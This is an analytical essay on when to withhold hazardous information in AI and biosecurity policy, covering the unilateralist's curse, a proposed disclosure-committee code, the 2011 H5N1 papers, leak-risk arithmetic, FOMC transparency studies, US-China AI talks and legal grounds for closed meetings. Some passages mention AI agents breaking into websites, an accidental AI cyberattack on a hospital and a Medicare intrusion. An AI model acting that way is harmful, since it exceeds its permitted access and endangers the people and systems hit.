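Suppose each of N parties independently has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful disclosure to be beneficial. The probability that at least one discloses is then 1 − (1 − p)^N. With five parties and a 10% chance of error each, that is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. If the five agree to follow a majority vote, the harmful disclosure goes ahead only when at least three are wrong, which has a probability of 10 × 0.1^3 × 0.9^2 + 5 × 0.1^4 × 0.9 + 0.1^5, or about 0.9%.

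The same problem can cause too much secrecy. Suppose a disclosure would be beneficial but needs the consent of all five parties, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting. At least one of them will then block it 41% of the time. Giving every committee member a veto may prevent reckless disclosures, but it will also suppress useful ones.

Besides voting, the parties could share their evidence and try to agree, although the evidence may itself be the dangerous information. People who cannot consult one another can each require a larger expected benefit before acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the required benefit should grow quickly with the number of people who could act. They also suggest that a person imagine how the others would vote and follow the imagined majority. They sum up such a rule as "comply in action, defy in thought", since people can follow it without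 changing their minds.

The calculations for five parties assume that their errors are independent, which is not true if they all rely on the same company briefing, the same faulty test or the opinion of one respected colleague. Suppose that a shared mistake misleads all five 5% of the time, and that otherwise each errs independently about 5.3% of the time. Each still has a 10% chance of error overall. The chance that at least one discloses falls to about 28%, but the chance that the majority is wrong rises to about 5%, roughly six times as high as before. If the five always made the same mistakes, a vote would not help. Members can reduce this danger by consulting different sources and writing down their judgements before they hear one another's.

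Voting can also stop someone who is right to disclose. Suppose a disclosure would be beneficial, but each of five group members has a 60% chance of opposing it out of a habit of secrecy. A majority would then block it about 68% of the time, but if each member could act alone, at least one would release it 92% of the time. Daniel Ellsberg may have been in this position when he leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the US military situation in Vietnam was. Bostrom and colleagues presume that most of Ellsberg's coworkers with access to the papers would have opposed the leak.

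Bostrom and colleagues concede that "it is not at all clear" that following their principle would have made things better historically. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on this concession to argue that people who acted alone have mostly done good. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse may have been useful in the past because it offset excessive deference to authority. How well each point applies depends on the setting. In a laboratory where researchers win prizes for publishing first, the greater risk may be disclosing too much, whereas officials who could lose their clearance for speaking are more likely to disclose too little.

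The outcome also depends on who can vote. If only people who know the secret may vote, the people it affects have no say. Bostrom and colleagues note that a wider electorate might have supported Ellsberg. But a group cannot ask millions of people to vote on a secret without revealing it, so it would need a few outsiders to represent them.

### A proposed procedure

Navaie has proposed a procedure, part of a wider code for AI safety research, that would bring outsiders into these decisions and record who made them. Under the code, researchers who want to withhold material must convene a committee of at least three people: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer unconnected with the study, and an outside expert in the subject. A company may replace the outside expert with its own safety team if the relevant knowledge is proprietary, but it must still name an external reviewer when researchers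 claim that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failures. Research that people will use to justify deploying a model or making a governance decision goes to a standing committee that keeps minutes, much like the boards that review the ethics of medical experiments.

The committee completes and signs a five-part template. Its members describe who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale. They estimate how plausible and how large the harm is, and consider whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it. Then they choose a disclosure level and set a date or condition for reconsidering the decision. If any part is missing, the committee should not approve the restriction.

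Navaie's code has four disclosure levels. The table applies them to a hypothetical test of whether an AI model can help someone make a poison.

| Level | What the researchers release | In the poison example |
|---|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, results and the method of evaluation, with data where the law allows | The whole test, including its questions |
| L1, public with redactions | The public material without the dangerous details, and a recorded reason for the redactions | The method and results, without questions that reveal the difficult steps |
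| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted outsiders on agreed terms | The full questions, to approved testers |
| L3, delayed release | A notice and a reason now, and the material later | A notice that the test exists, with the questions to follow once safeguards are in place |

The researchers also add an entry to a public log, giving the disclosure level, the kinds of material withheld, the date for reconsideration and the names of the committee members who signed. Anyone can appeal on the grounds that the restriction is too broad, the committee was not independent enough, or the restriction has outlasted its review date. A new committee hears the appeal, and at least half its members must not have taken part in the original decision.

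This would close some of the gaps that Kembery found in Conjecture's policy, which relied largely on one unaccountable coordinator. Named committee members would have their reputations at stake, and critics would know whom to challenge. The review date would stop a temporary restriction from becoming permanent because nobody revisited it.

But the template has entries only for harm and ways of reducing it, not for what defenders or the public would lose if the material stayed secret. It also doesn't explicitly cover how much attackers could do without the material. A committee could fill in every part carefully and still withhold something whose release would do more good than harm. The procedure also doesn't specify how members should vote, so a committee could require unanimity and give each member a veto. The public log may be an attention hazard if attackers can learn from an entry which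 subject to search. Navaie tries to limit this risk by keeping the entries brief.

The procedure is only a proposal. Navaie describes the wider code as "not a validated intervention" and suggests trials comparing groups that use it with groups that do not. So far, Navaie has tested the code's scoring system on eight well-known papers, with a second person scoring three of them. This tested whether two people could apply the scores consistently, not whether the committees would make better decisions about secrecy. Navaie also expects that a laboratory adopting the code alone would take on burdens that its rivals avoid, and suggests that journals, research funders or regulators could require it of everyone.

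### The bird flu papers of 2011

In 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of US experts, had to judge whether publishing two papers on H5N1, a bird flu virus, would do more harm than good. Teams led by Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study human influenza. The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, whose editors asked the NSABB to review them. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, there was no precedent for withholding the results of publicly funded research at that stage because of possible misuse.

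The potential harm was enormous but hard to estimate. By January 2012, H5N1 had killed 340 of the 577 people with confirmed infections. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* recounts that some scientists thought these figures exaggerated the death rate because hospitals saw only the severe cases. Others defended the high estimates. Nobody knew how deadly an altered virus would be if it spread among people.

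In December 2011 the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. It recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out details that would let others repeat the experiments. The board thought the public needed to know that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, but did not need instructions for making such a virus. The journals and the researchers reluctantly agreed, on condition that health authorities and other flu researchers could get the missing details if they needed them.

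That condition proved difficult to meet. Experts convened by the World Health Organization in February 2012 concluded that nobody could quickly set up a system for sharing the details, as CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012) reported. Export-control laws were one obstacle because, according to CTV News, they would have prevented sharing the data if the journals published redacted papers. The researchers also presented new data and clarifications at the February meeting and then revised their papers.

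The board met again on 29 and 30 March, in a closed session that included a classified briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that the members voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

The majority had revised its view of both the harm and the benefit. The mutations in the papers no longer appeared to it to produce a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. New evidence on how the virus was evolving in nature suggested that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. The majority also feared that other countries would see the United States as withholding useful health information and become less willing to cooperate against a pandemic.

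The six dissenters disagreed with the majority about both the harm and the benefit of Fouchier's paper. They thought the altered viruses appeared as dangerous as the original strain, and that someone could misuse the paper in the near term. They also doubted that it would help much with surveillance, because wild viruses might evolve along a different path and existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

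According to CTV News, one member said after the March meeting that the board would have preferred to keep its original recommendation but had concluded this was not feasible. If that is right, the reversal does not show that the first decision was a mistake. In December the board thought it could give the details to the health officials who needed them while keeping them from attackers, but by March it believed that withholding them from the public would also keep them from those officials.

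Members also disputed how the board heard its evidence. Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters, complained in a leaked letter that officials had arranged a "one-sided" meeting to produce the outcome they wanted. He noted that the board heard how the papers could help surveillance, but had no briefing on how well existing surveillance worked. David Relman, another dissenter, called the concerns legitimate. If Osterholm was right, the 12 votes for publication were not independent judgements, because the same selection of evidence could have misled many members in the same way, though it did not persuade the six who voted against.

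Even after the reversal, the board wanted some information withheld. At the March meeting, Fouchier told the board about another mutation, not included in his paper, that made it easier to produce a virus able to spread between mammals. NSABB recommended that he add nothing to the paper that would enable someone to make a virus both highly lethal and transmissible through the air. The board published the dissenters' reasons alongside the majority's, but several members complained that they had not had a chance to approve the final wording.

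On 20 April 2012, the US health secretary accepted the board's recommendations, including its request that the government quickly develop a way to give controlled access to sensitive research.

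## Why fewer people are told: leaks, frankness and trust

The board that reviewed the bird flu papers heard its classified briefing in a closed session. Governments and AI companies often narrow the audience further, for three reasons. A secret is less likely to leak if fewer people know it. People may speak more frankly if they don't expect the public to read their words. And companies or rival governments may refuse to speak unless they trust everyone in the room.

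Leaks are directly relevant to information hazards, because the harm comes from a dangerous fact reaching someone who will misuse it. Frankness is usually a separate concern. A civil servant may fear ridicule for sharing a half-formed proposal with colleagues, but publishing the proposal wouldn't endanger anyone. Trust is sometimes relevant, since a company that asks for confidentiality may be protecting a dangerous method, but it may instead be protecting a product plan or its reputation.

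The right precaution depends on why fewer people are told. Withholding the minutes for five years might be enough to keep a discussion frank, but publishing them even then would be reckless if they explained how to make a virus.

### How the risk of a leak grows with the group

Suppose that n people know a secret and that each has the same probability p of leaking it, whether on purpose, through carelessness or because someone steals it from them. Suppose also that one person's leak has no bearing on anyone else's. Each person keeps the secret with probability 1 − p, so all n keep it with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability that at least one of them leaks it is therefore

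1 − (1 − p)^n

The same formula describes the unilateralist's curse, except that p now covers accidents and theft as well as mistaken decisions to disclose.

One more person raises the risk to 1 − (1 − p)^(n+1). Subtracting the old risk from the new one leaves (1 − p)^n − (1 − p)^(n+1), which simplifies to

p(1 − p)^n

Telling one more person a secret raises the risk of a leak by the probability that the new person leaks it and nobody else does. This added risk falls as the group grows, because someone else would probably have leaked the secret anyway.

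The table uses a p of 1%, which is an illustration and not a measurement.

| People who know | Chance of at least one leak | Risk added by one more person |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8% | 0.92 percentage points |
| 50 | 39% | 0.61 percentage points |
| 200 | 87% | 0.13 percentage points |

Adding 42 people raises the risk of a leak by about 32 percentage points in the group of 8, but by less than 5 points in the group of 200.

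A medium-sized group can therefore be the worst choice. Suppose a leak would do $10 million of damage and telling each person brings a benefit of $30,000. With 120 people, the chance of a leak is about 70%, so the expected damage is $7 million against a benefit of $3.6 million. The benefit equals the expected damage at about 320 people. Beyond that, the benefit keeps growing, but the expected damage cannot exceed $10 million. On these assumptions, the best policy is to tell nobody or, if more than about 320 people would benefit, to tell all of them.

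In practice some people are much more useful than others, and a group should start with them. Adding a ninth person raises expected damage by about $92,000, so the group should include an engineer who could save $1 million by writing a repair, but not an observer whose presence is worth $20,000. That observer would be worth adding to a group of 200, where one more person raises expected damage by only about $13,000.

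An organiser who wants to brief 200 people should therefore plan for the information to become public, for example by waiting until a fix is ready. If each senator had a 1% chance of leaking, a briefing for all 100, like the one in July 2023, would leak about 63% of the time, even without counting briefers and staff. Briefings of that size are better suited to information whose release would be awkward but not disastrous.

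The argument for adding people to an already large group fails when a leak could do enormous damage. If a leak could do $10 billion of damage, telling a 201st person would still add about $13 million of expected damage. A 13% chance of keeping the recipe for a dangerous virus secret is also far better than no chance.

The risk of a leak grows with time as well as with the number of people who know the secret. If each person has a 1% chance of leaking it in any one year, eight people who keep it for five years run the same risk as 40 people who keep it for one year, about 33%. A small group is therefore much better at keeping a software flaw secret until its repair next month than at keeping a fact secret that will stay dangerous for decades.

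Leaks are not independent, which can make the formula wrong in either direction. If eight people read a secret on the same badly protected server, one break-in can expose it. Suppose the break-in has a 5% chance of happening and each reader separately has a 1% chance of leaking the secret. The total risk is then about 12%, and halving the group only reduces it to about 9%. Better server security would help more than a smaller group.

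Some secrets are also more tempting to leak than others. Suppose each person's chance of leaking is 0.2% for half of all secrets and 1.8% for the other half. The average is still 1%, and a group of eight still leaks about 8% of the time, but a group of 200 leaks about 65% of the time instead of 87%. But each person's chance of leaking may also rise with the size of the group, because a leaker among 200 people is harder to identify than one among eight and may expect to get away with it.

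### Frankness: the Federal Reserve's transcripts

The idea that people speak more openly in private is old. James Madison thought the delegates who wrote the US Constitution in 1787 would have been more reluctant to give their true opinions in public. The idea is hard to test because researchers usually have no record of what people say when they believe nobody will publish it.

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, accidentally produced such a record. Its 19 members are the seven Federal Reserve governors and the 12 regional bank presidents, and 12 of the 19 vote at any given meeting. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993 most members learned that the staff had kept typed transcripts.

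Under pressure from Congress, the Federal Reserve agreed to publish the old transcripts and later extended the policy to new ones, with a five-year delay. In practice the public waits six years for significant portions, according to the Kansas City Fed's *A Corollary of Accountability*. Alan Greenspan, then the chairman, had told Congress he feared publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

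Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, tested whether he was right. They used transcripts from 1989 to 1997 to code whether each member spoke against Greenspan's interest rate proposal, which he announced before asking for the others' views. After 1993, members were less likely to disagree with him aloud, even after accounting for economic conditions and the Federal Reserve's own inflation forecasts. In their 2004 working paper, they found the same change in members' opinions about the likely direction of future policy.

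Votes are a useful comparison because the Federal Reserve published them both before and after 1993. The new policy therefore gave members no new reason to vote differently, and Meade and Stasavage found that voting did not change. Members did become less likely to argue against a proposal and then vote for it, as one would expect if they had begun to worry about appearing inconsistent.

Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, found that members disagreed with Greenspan's interest-rate proposals over the same years more often than the official votes showed. Voting members disagreed aloud 11.8% of the time and non-voting members 19.3% of the time, but only 7.5% of official votes were dissents. Meade had originally reported disagreement rates of 28% and 34%, and she maintained that her main conclusions still held after the correction. She did not say whether the error also affected the 2008 study.

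Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, looked for both benefits and harms from publishing transcripts. A member who expects outsiders to read a transcript has a reason to avoid standing out, but also a reason to prepare. They studied the 19 people who were members in late 1993, over the same eight years, and used software to sort what members said by topic. They analysed two parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members gave views of the economy that they had spent weeks preparing. In the second, they responded to Greenspan's proposal and had to improvise more.

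After 1993 the discussion of policy became more scripted. The average member used about 30% more words and 45% more numbers, but made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions. In the discussion of the economy, members used 53% more numbers.

Something other than publication might explain these averages. The economy changed during those years, and the Federal Reserve began to edit its transcripts lightly, which could have removed short interruptions. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newcomers with members who had 20 more years of experience in the Federal Reserve system. Publication should affect newcomers more because they have more of their reputation still to build, whereas a recession or a new editing policy would affect everyone at the meeting.

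The comparison showed both effects. When members discussed the economy, newcomers' use of numbers rose relative to veterans' by 48% of its earlier average, and newcomers covered a wider range of topics. When members discussed policy, newcomers' questions fell relative to veterans' by 52% of the earlier average and their statements by 34%, and they kept to a narrower range of topics. Hansen and colleagues also estimated from members' words how likely each was to voice no disagreement with Greenspan. That likelihood rose for newcomers relative to veterans, but only by 3.5% of its earlier average.

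The evidence that newcomers disagreed less is weaker than the evidence that they asked fewer questions. When Hansen and colleagues repeated the comparison with Meade and Stasavage's measure of spoken disagreement, the effect was in the same direction but not statistically significant. Their own estimate was also not significant when they sorted the words into 70 topics instead of 40. They also repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990 and found almost no significant differences, which suggests that newcomers and veterans were not already diverging.

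To see which effect was larger, Hansen and colleagues measured whether others later discussed the topics a member had raised. By this measure, newcomers became more influential after 1993. Their influence on what Greenspan discussed at the next meeting rose, relative to that of veterans, by between 1.6% and 12.4%, depending on how the researchers measured similarity. Hansen and colleagues concluded that the benefit of better preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity. That conclusion depends on their measure, which would also make newcomers appear influential if they were just good at guessing which topics would come up next. They also cautioned that their results do not show that interest-rate decisions improved.

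These studies support only a narrow case for secrecy in AI policy. The FOMC met in private both before and after 1993, but after the change members expected their discussions to be published five years later. The studies are therefore weak evidence about how a closed session differs from a televised hearing, where the pressure to perform is immediate and probably stronger.

The FOMC's members also had similar expertise, read the same briefing papers and shared a task, but a meeting on AI may bring together a company, its regulator and legislators who know much less than either. In private, the company's staff may be more willing to admit what worries them, but they are also freer to exaggerate, as Sam Altman may have done in his private warning about a Chinese AGI project. Publishing discussions encourages participants to prepare more, which may help officials who are new to AI the most.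 If those officials resemble the FOMC's newcomers, though, publication will also lead them to ask fewer questions.

Splitting a meeting in two can preserve some of both benefits. Hansen and colleagues point to the Bank of England, whose rate-setting committee debated freely on one day and read prepared statements on the next. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day after eight years, but not of the first. An AI advisory panel could do something similar, although most of the models it discussed would be obsolete after eight years. The panel would have to remove dangerous details from the published statements however long the delay.

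Publication can also move frank conversation into private. Greenspan was known to visit governors individually before meetings, and no transcript recorded those talks. Hansen and colleagues found stronger main results when they left the governors out, so these visits probably do not explain the changes they measured. But a panel that must publish everything it says has a similar incentive to settle difficult questions in private conversations, where nobody keeps a record and some members may not be present. Small groups can also fail to pool the facts their members hold, even when everyone is willing to speak.

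### Why companies and rival states want confidentiality

If a company tells officials about a dangerous failure and the news spreads, customers may leave, people who were harmed may sue, and competitors may learn what the company was working on. Much of the benefit of the disclosure goes to other people, such as the users of a rival's model with the same weakness. Unless a law requires the company to report the failure, it has a reason to say little or nothing. A promise of confidentiality reduces these risks and can bring hazards to the attention of people able to fix them.

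A promise of confidentiality fails if even one person who hears the information breaks it. This is one reason to keep inviting the same people. *International AI safety dialogues*, a 2023 guide by Guest, Aird and Heide, notes that repeated meetings can build stronger relationships, while inviting new participants creates more relationships. New participants also increase the number of people who know the group's secrets. If a group of 20 replaces five people at each of its next four meetings and tells the new members everything, 40 people will eventually know. If each person has an independent 1% chance of leaking, the risk of a leak rises from about 18% to 33%.

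Rival governments find it harder to share sensitive information, because each may see the other as the party most likely to misuse it. Unofficial meetings, known as track II dialogues, avoid part of this problem. The participants are private citizens, such as AI researchers, who speak for themselves and cannot commit their governments to anything. If some officials also attend in an unofficial capacity, the meeting is called a track 1.5 dialogue.

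Guest and colleagues wrote a 2023 guide to holding such dialogues between Americans and Chinese for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They recommend keeping confidential who said what, for example under the Chatham House Rule. They suggest that organisers also consider concealing who attended, because outsiders may accuse participants of dealing improperly with an adversary, which could damage their careers. Concealing every name could make the dialogue less credible, so organisers might announce some of them. The guide draws on earlier dialogues, research on diplomacy and its authors' experience, and does not test the recommendations by experiment.

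Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants in track II dialogues to have closer ties to their government, on average, than American participants have to theirs. They compare this with the Pugwash Conferences, where Soviet participants had closer government ties than the Americans did. Participants in a track II dialogue should therefore assume that anything said there may reach the other government, even if it is never made public.

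Guest and colleagues also suggest publishing a summary afterwards if the participants agree. The summary could make it common knowledge that experts in both countries are worried, so that everyone knows it and knows that the others know it. Without that, each side might hold back from safety measures because it believes the other would not take them.

### Disclosing capabilities by accident

People who meet to discuss AI safety can reveal more than they intended. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, distinguish two dangers. "Proliferation" is the spread of knowledge about how to build more capable systems with offensive or dual-use (both civilian and military) abilities. "Unintended capabilities disclosure" is the spread of information that a government wants kept private about how capable its country's or a company's systems already are.

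Proliferation can happen because some safety methods also make AI more useful. For example, training a model on people's judgements of its answers makes it easier to steer, and therefore safer in some respects, but also more valuable to anyone who wants to use it, including a rival's armed forces. A researcher who explains such a method in detail may pass on both benefits.

A participant might disclose capabilities on purpose, perhaps believing that openness builds trust. More often, people may disclose them accidentally in ordinary conversation. Guest and Williams give the example of people discussing which areas of research their countries or companies are investing in. It may be difficult to discuss this without suggesting what the systems can do.

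A government that learns of a rival's strength in cyber defence might invest more in cyberattack or compete in some other way. If it learns that the AI controlling a rival's infrastructure is unreliable, it knows what to target. It might also behave more aggressively once it is surer of what the rival can do. Deliberate disclosure can have the opposite effect. Some arms-control agreements have reduced the fear of surprise attack by letting each side know what the other had.

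It is less clear whether such disclosures would speed up a race to build AI. Guest and Williams compare two mathematical models. In one, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, more information about rivals' capabilities increases the danger. In a later one, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, more information increases the danger only when a small lead makes a competitor much more likely to win. Both models rest on strong assumptions, for example that each developer behaves like a single, consistent decision-maker. Guest and Williams therefore treat national security as a sounder reason for caution than the fear of a race.

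Participants can still discuss many subjects at lower risk. Guest and Williams suggest comparing experience with regulation, lessons from testing models before release, norms about what researchers should publish, and "red lines" that no developer should cross. They also include some technical subjects, such as detecting when an AI system is behaving in an unusual and possibly dangerous way. Participants can explain how they organise outside audits, for instance, without revealing how their latest model performed in one. This advice covers the agenda but not other risks, such as spies who might approach participants at the hotel. Guest and Williams also leave open how much safety benefit would justify a given risk of disclosure.

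### The US–China AI dialogue

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Washington, the White House announced an official US-China "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits. The next exchange is due by November. The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

Here "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of any ability. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). But China's State Council called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement the next day, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes alongside the American text. The two governments otherwise described the agreement in nearly the same words.

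Neither text defines an incident. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reported that Paul Triolo, a China and technology policy specialist, expects one likely reason for an alert to be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thinks the governments would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks. She argues that news of an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly.

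Any useful warning would disclose something about capabilities. Suppose the United States told China that an American AI agent had broken into a Chinese water company. China would need to know which computers to disconnect, but it would also learn that an American model could defeat that company's defences. The United States would send such a warning only if it expected China to treat the break-in as an accident, not an attack. Triolo told VOA that the channel could stay useful when tensions are high, but its survival would depend on how the governments protect sensitive information.

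A government also can't pass on what it doesn't know. Triolo said that both countries would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents at home, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other. In the Medicare intrusion, for example, the governments could not have used a hotline to warn each other until OpenAI had told one of them.

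Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most that relations between the United States and China allow. China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. McGuire still thought talks could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence in the other.

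In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the channel would let either country promptly warn the other about serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He also said he expected the countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Guest and Williams' advice suggests they could do this with less risk by comparing who carries out the tests and what happens when a model fails, while withholding their test questions about weapons and their own models' results.

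As of 17 November, the next round of U.S.-China AI talks was still due. Public statements left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Naming the office responsible would not help anyone attack a hospital, so an information hazard is an unlikely reason for the omission. The governments may not have decided yet.

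## How a meeting is closed and what is made public afterwards

The rules for closing a meeting depend mainly on who holds it. A US agency that consults a committee of outside experts must normally let the public watch, and needs a legal reason to close the meeting. Members of Congress can invite the same experts to a private briefing without giving a reason. Even when a legal reason is required, it may have nothing to do with dangerous information, because some grounds for secrecy protect a company's business or the frankness of advice.

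Suppose the AI developer in the hospital example offers to explain the flaw to a committee of outside experts who advise the US Department of Commerce. The repair is still a month away. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 makes the meetings of most such committees open to the public by default, including those of the biosecurity board that reviewed the bird flu papers.

The official responsible for the committee would propose closing the part of the meeting about the flaw. The head of the department would then have to approve the closure in writing, with reasons. The department would announce the meeting in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, normally at least 15 days ahead, and explain why part of the meeting would be closed.

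The reasons for closing a meeting must come from a list of ten in the Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976. Three matter most for AI: classified information, trade secrets and other confidential commercial information, and information whose early release would seriously frustrate a planned agency action. The list does not include the wish to speak frankly, which agencies had often used as a ground for closing committee meetings until Congress removed it in 1976.

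The committee's members, the officials and the developer's staff would attend the closed part. The committee would still have to keep detailed minutes of who attended, what they discussed and what they concluded. At least once a year it would have to publish a summary of what it did in closed sessions. Anyone could ask for the minutes or sue the department for closing the meeting unlawfully. But the meeting would probably be over by the time a court ruled, so the judge could order the release of records but could not let the public hear the discussion.

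### What a government may classify

Classification is the strictest of these grounds. Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in December 2009, sets four conditions for it. The official classifying the information must have the authority to do so. The US government must own, produce or control the information. The information must fall into one of the order's categories, which include weapons of mass destruction and weaknesses in systems that matter to national security. The official must also reasonably expect unauthorised disclosure to damage national security, and be able to identify or describe the damage.

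The second condition limits the government's power to classify a company's discoveries. The developer found the hospital flaw with its own model, so officials could not normally classify the finding, however dangerous it was. They could classify their own analysis of which military hospitals were exposed. When a company tests a model together with an intelligence agency, the government helps produce the results and can classify them much more easily.

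The order also forbids officials from classifying information to hide a mistake or a breach of the law, spare anyone embarrassment, or limit competition. Someone with authorised access to a document can challenge its classification. Members of the public can ask an agency to review whether a document still needs to be secret, but they are at a disadvantage because they have to argue about something they have not read.

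In the hospital example, the department would probably close the meeting because the developer's information was commercially confidential. This would keep attackers from learning about the flaw, but for a reason unrelated to the danger. The same reason would also cover a harmless product plan, and it could still apply after every hospital had installed the repair.

### Requesting the records

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a US agency, which can withhold them under nine exemptions. Three of these roughly match the motives for secrecy in AI policy. The Treasury's alcohol and tobacco bureau (TTB) reproduces their wording in its *Overview of Exemptions*.

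Exemption 1 protects classified information only if it is "in fact properly classified", so a classification stamp alone is not legally enough. But judges usually defer to the government's view of what would damage national security.

Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from someone else. An AI company's unpublished test results could qualify. In 2019 the Supreme Court made this exemption easier to use. It ruled that information is confidential if its owner customarily keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy, even if releasing it would not cause substantial competitive harm. The court left open whether such an assurance is always necessary.

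Exemption 5 covers memorandums and letters within or between agencies, including the advice officials give before a decision. CSOSA, the federal agency that supervises offenders in Washington, says the exemption protects opinions, conclusions and recommendations. An official's candid doubts about a proposed AI rule could therefore remain private even if releasing them would not help an attacker. The protection for deliberation ends once a record is 25 years old. The exemption does not usually cover a company lobbying for its own interests, since a company is not an agency.

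A separate exemption applies when another law requires secrecy. For example, the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 protects some information that companies voluntarily give the Department of Homeland Security about the security of vital systems. If the developer reported the hospital flaw to that department instead of Commerce, the Act, which was written with such dangers in mind, might cover it.

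An agency that withholds part of a record must release whatever it can reasonably separate from the rest. Since 2016 it may withhold information only if it foresees harm to an interest that the exemption protects, or if another law forbids disclosure. A requester who disagrees can appeal within the agency and then go to a federal court, where the agency must justify its decision. The judge can read the disputed record in private, so someone independent can check a claim that information is hazardous without making the information public.

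### Britain and the European Union

Britain's central government has no general duty to open its advisers' meetings, so the AI Security Institute can hold a private roundtable without invoking a legal ground. Because the institute is part of a government department, people can ask for its records afterwards under the Freedom of Information Act 2000.

Two of the British exemptions concern security. Section 23 covers information that came from or relates to bodies such as the intelligence agencies MI5 and GCHQ. It is absolute, so the government does not have to consider whether publication would be in the public interest. Section 24 covers other information that the government needs to withhold to safeguard national security. Officials must weigh the public interest before withholding this information, although a minister can certify that the exemption is needed.

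Section 35 lets officials withhold information about the formulation of government policy. Section 36 lets them withhold, among other things, information whose release would be likely to inhibit "free and frank" advice, but only if a minister or another designated person reasonably believes that such harm is likely. Section 43 covers commercial information. Under all three, the government must still release the information unless the public interest in withholding it outweighs the public interest in releasing it. Someone who is refused can ask the department to reconsider, then complain to the Information Commissioner and appeal to a tribunal.

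Article 78 of the EU AI Act places a duty of confidentiality on the European Commission, national authorities and others who obtain information while applying the Act, but does not deal with who may attend a meeting. They must protect trade secrets, including source code, as well as public and national security, inspections and legal proceedings. The duty also covers what the Commission learns from developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

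Article 78 limits how much sensitive information could leak by allowing authorities to request only the data they strictly need to assess a risk or use their powers, and by requiring them to delete it once they no longer need it. Its duty of confidentiality does not prevent authorities from exchanging information with one another or issuing warnings.

| What the ground protects | US advisory committee meetings | US agency records | UK government records | Article 78 of the EU AI Act |
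|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Classified information | Exemption 1 | Sections 23 and 24 | Public and national security, classified information |
| Business | Trade secrets and confidential commercial information | Exemption 4 | Section 43 | Trade secrets, including source code |
| Frank advice | No such ground | Exemption 5 | Sections 35 and 36 | No such ground |

EU institutions can protect their internal deliberations under a separate regulation on access to documents. The empty cells in the table therefore mean only that European officials need another law to withhold their advice.

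None of these systems lists "information hazard" as a ground for withholding information. The security grounds come closest, but they were designed to protect state secrets. A company's unclassified method for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities may fit the commercial ground better.

### Congress makes its own rules

The Freedom of Information Act and the advisory committee law apply to the executive branch, not to Congress. Each chamber has its own rules for closing committee meetings.

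A Senate committee must vote in public to close a meeting, and a majority of its members must agree. The permitted grounds include national defence secrets, confidential foreign relations matters and some commercial information. A House committee also votes in public, with a majority of its members present. It can close a hearing if open testimony would endanger national security, compromise sensitive law enforcement information, defame someone, or break a law or a House rule. Neither chamber's rules allow a committee to close a meeting just so that people can speak more frankly.

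These rules apply to formal committee meetings and hearings. Briefings, forums and roundtables are usually neither, so their organisers can exclude the public without holding a vote or giving a reason. Much of what Congress has heard about AI in private came from such events.

The Senate held its first AI Insight Forum, on 13 September 2023, without the press or the public. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, organised it with three other senators in place of hearings built around senators' questions. He wanted experts to talk to one another "while senators and our staffs and others just listen", VentureBeat reported. The organisers invited every senator and admitted 22 guests. Twelve guests, including Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg, were current or former heads or co-founders of technology companies, and three were union leaders.

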